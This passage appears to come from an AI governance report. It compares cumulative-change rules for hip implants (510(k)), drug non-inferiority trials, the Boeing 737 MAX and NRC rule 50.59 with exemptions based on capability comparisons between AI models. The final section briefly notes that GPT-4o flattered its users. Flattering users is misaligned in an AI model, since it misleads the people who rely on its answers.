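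In the ASR, metal rubbed on metal and shed tiny particles, which caused pain and inflammation around the joint. DePuy introduced the implant in 2003, and according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, both versions entered the European market through a similar equivalence clause. The Australian joint registry, which records hip operations and repeat operations, reported high failure rates from 2007. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010. About 93,000 patients worldwide had received it by then, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. If surgeons used it at a steady rate, roughly 40,000 of those patients had the operation after the first Australian report.

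Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, because the ASR's high rate of repeat operations was evident after nine months in the registry's comparison with conventional hips. They also supported an official registry in the United States, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Redberg told UCSF (2013), her university, that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomised trial, and that risky devices should have to go through both premarket approval and a randomised trial.

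The FDA first responded after the recall. In May 2011 it ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products were performing in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016 it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips. These measures applied only to metal-on-metal hips, and companies can still use a 510(k)-cleared device as a predicate for most other kinds of implant.

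Medical devices that contain AI now depend heavily on this route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. Four in five cited a single predicate. Together, the devices relied on 141 different main predicates, 137 of which had also been cleared through 510(k). About a third of the main predicates (50) did not use machine learning. That weakens the case for equivalence, because a system that learned its task from data can fail in ways that a predecessor without machine learning could not.

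Defenders of 510(k) say that most cleared devices perform well. The ASR case does not refute this, because Ardaugh and colleagues chose a device that had failed, which shows how a bad device can get through but not how often that happens. The published evidence on AI devices does not settle the question either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found study details for only 368 of 691 devices, and six of those studies were randomised trials. For most of these products, nobody outside the company can tell whether equivalence to the predicate led to good results for patients.

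### Drugs

When an effective treatment already exists, it can be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers often run a non-inferiority trial. The trial aims to show that a new drug is worse than the existing one by less than a set margin. Patients may accept a slightly weaker drug if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how benefit can gradually be lost when each slightly weaker drug becomes the comparator for the next trial, which researchers call biocreep.

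Suppose drug A cures 80% of patients, 60% would recover without treatment, and a new drug can be approved if its cure rate is at most 5 points below that of the previous drug. Each new drug is 3 points worse than the one before.

| Drug | Compared with | True cure rate | Points below drug A | Gain over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Placebo | 80% | 0 | 20 points |
| B | A | 77% | 3 | 17 points |
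| C | B | 74% | 6 | 14 points |
| D | C | 71% | 9 | 11 points |
| E | D | 68% | 12 | 8 points |

Each drug is within the margin of the drug it was compared with, but drug E provides 60% less benefit than drug A. Drug E would almost certainly have failed a trial against drug A.

The chance of such a chain depends on the trials. With 1,000 patients in each group and the usual statistical test, a drug exactly as good as its comparator passes about 80% of the time, and one that is 3 points worse passes about 19% of the time. If companies tested only one of these worse drugs in each generation, the whole chain from A to E would occur about once in 1,000 attempts. But if five companies each tested one in every generation, and doctors adopted any that passed, the chance would rise to about one in seven. Biocreep is therefore much more likely when many companies are testing drugs than the error rate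 of a single trial suggests.

Badly run trials make this even more likely. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers accept a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that is worse by the full margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, this chance can rise to 8–10%, because switching makes the two groups look alike. If the chance were 10%, two such drugs in a row would pass 1% of the time, compared with 0.06% at the intended rate. The paper also simulates four successive trials of treatments 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original, to show how poor adherence lets the decline continue.

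Regulators have tried to control this by restricting the margin. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, the FDA and its European counterpart expect researchers to calculate two limits and use the narrower. One typically preserves at least half of the comparator's benefit, and the other is the largest loss doctors would accept. But in the example, each new drug keeps more than 70% of its comparator's benefit, and E still ends up with 40% of A's. The paper concludes from registered and published trials that the choice of margin does not protect against an average decline.

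The more effective remedy is to change the comparator. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials against placebo, so that the total loss of effectiveness counts. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* addresses a related problem in finding the shortest course of treatment that still works. If researchers test ever shorter courses and compare each with the one before, cure rates can gradually fall. Testing all the lengths in one trial avoids this.

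### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017, it approved the fourth generation, the 737 MAX, by amending the existing certificate instead of issuing a new one. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts that the change affects, meet the safety regulations, but it does not have to reassess the rest. Some parts can meet an older version of the regulations, for instance if the change is not significant or if meeting the latest version would be impractical. The MAX met a mixture of regulations dating from 1967 onwards.

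Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The FAA then asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), submitted *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

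The panel concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule was effective for "discrete changes" but did not adequately address cumulative effects, how systems work together, or how pilots respond. For example, Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, when it was relatively benign, then modified it to act at low speed as well, which made it much more aggressive. The safety documents did not keep up with these changes, and nobody submitted an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without examining closely enough whether they still applied.

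One assumption was that pilots who felt heavy resistance in the controls would immediately correct the aircraft's trim, but the crews in the two crashes did not respond that way. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs was not fully aware of the system.

Outside scrutiny of the comparison was weak. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and JATR found signs of undue pressure on some of them. JATR did not object to delegation if the regulator has enough experts to oversee the work, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

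Panel members recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, and give more scrutiny to changes with larger effects. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate. These were the views of individual members, since the FAA had not asked for a consensus.

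The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and addressed the aircraft's faults before the rule for approving amended designs. The first three safety issues in the conclusions of FAA (2022) are that MCAS relied on a single sensor, could repeat its command after resetting, and had too much power over the aircraft's trim. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to re-examine how it approves amended designs and to begin revising the process. Fixing one aircraft is quicker than changing a rule that several countries share, but until the rule changes, another aircraft can go through the same kind of review.

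### Nuclear plants

Operators of US nuclear plants constantly replace equipment and revise procedures. A rule known as 50.59 lets them make many of these changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires approval if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident happens, how likely important equipment is to fail, or how much harm either would do. It also requires approval if the change could create a new type of accident or an equipment failure with a different result, or would exceed or alter certain design limits.

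Before 1999, nuclear plant operators needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" at all. The NRC explained its revision in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), writing that a strict reading of this rule had burdened the industry without clear safety benefits. It argued that a minimal increase would not affect the basis for the original licence, because the limits on radiation doses were already conservative. This engineering argument is not based on accident records, and it depends on the limits being as cautious as the NRC thought.

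Operators must judge each change against the plant as it now is, including earlier changes, not against the plant that the NRC originally licensed. By itself, this rule would allow the accumulation described in the last section, but the NRC limited the size of each step for radiation doses. An increase counts as minimal only if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

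Suppose the calculated dose to someone's thyroid at the plant boundary is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 300. The gap is 275, so the first change may add up to a tenth of that, 27.5 rem. If it adds the full amount, the next may add only 24.75, because the gap has shrunk. After *n* changes of the largest permitted size, an original gap of *g* becomes *g* × 0.9^*n*. After ten such changes the dose would be about 204 rem, and no number of them could take it to 300 without approval. The NRC also uses lower guideline values for some accidents. For a fuel-handling accident the value is 75 rem, so the second change in this example would need approval because it would raise the dose to 77.25.

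The increase permitted without approval becomes very small close to a limit. In one of the NRC's examples, control room operators would receive 4 rem in an accident, and the limit is 5 rem. A change that raised the dose to 4.5 rem would need approval, because only an increase of up to 0.1 rem would count as minimal. The square-root rule in the last section works on the same principle.

Another criterion covers changes to the method of calculation used in the safety analysis. An operator needs approval for such a change unless the new results are essentially the same or more cautious, or the NRC has already approved the method for that purpose. Without this criterion, an operator could make a riskier plant look unchanged by switching to a more favourable method. Operators must also record why each change did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

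For changes that do need approval, the NRC has separate guidance based on the risk of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million per year counts as very small, and the NRC would not normally consider a change that adds more than one in 100,000. For increases between those figures, the operator has to show that the plant's total risk is below one in 10,000. A hundred increases of just under one in a million would add up to almost that total, so if the results approach these limits, the operator should report the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in risk.

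In 1999 the NRC decided against using those risk figures for changes that operators make on their own, because the two rules dealt with different kinds of accident. It may now reverse that decision. According to Power Magazine, the agency proposed 17 changes to reactor licensing on July 1, 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* explains that one of them would let operators use calculated risk to show that an increase is minimal. Operators with an acceptable programme for checking their methods could also make some changes to those methods without the review now required. This would save work, but it would weaken the safeguard against favourable changes of method unless the checks are good.

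### How closely these cases resemble AI models

AI governance researchers already borrow from these industries, as Stelling and colleagues did for their criteria for scoring developers' policies. They assessed each policy as a whole, so applying the four histories to exemptions based on capability comparisons is an inference.

| Product | Pace of change | How harm becomes visible | Is the reference still available? |
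|---|---|---|---|
| Hip implants | Years between designs | Repeat operations, which registries record | Sometimes not, because surgeons have abandoned it |
| Drugs | One or more trials for each generation | Trials measure cure rates directly | Usually, but the original placebo comparison may be old |
| Aircraft | Four generations of the 737 in 50 years | Crashes are rare, public and closely investigated | Usually, because older versions keep flying |
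| Nuclear plants | Frequent small changes | Severe accidents are too rare to count | Mostly as documents, because the plant itself has changed |
| AI models | Several releases a year | Some harms show within days, others may never be traced to a model | Yes, if the developer keeps a copy |

AI changes much faster than the other products. The Australian registry needed nine months of data to show that the ASR was failing. A developer that releases six models a year would have released four more in that time, each perhaps exempt because it resembled the first. The NRC's 24-month reporting interval would be far too long for AI.

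Harm from AI is also harder to observe, at least for the risks that these assessments mainly cover. The registry could link each failed hip to a product because hospitals recorded both. If a model helped someone make a weapon, investigators might never learn that a model was involved. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days only because millions of people could see it. Nuclear power is the closest parallel for rare catastrophes, because its regulators also cannot wait for accidents to show that a rule is too loose. But nuclear engineers have a numerical limit and established ways to calculate how far a plant is from it. AI developers could copy the 10% rule only where they can estimate how far a model is from a limit, and the estimates in earlier sections often vary by a factor of two or more.

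Comparison with an earlier product is easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can retest an old model beside the new one. Nobody can do this with an abandoned implant or with a nuclear plant as it was in 1975. An AI developer that adopts a better test can therefore satisfy the purpose of the NRC's rule on methods by testing both models again. It can also directly measure the total gain in capability since its last full assessment, whereas drug researchers have to rely on old placebo trials to measure the total loss of effectiveness since drug A.

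However, a copy of the model does not preserve the conditions in which the developer judged it safe. Boeing could have compared the MAX with its predecessor on every instrument and still carried over the same assumptions about the plane's pilots.
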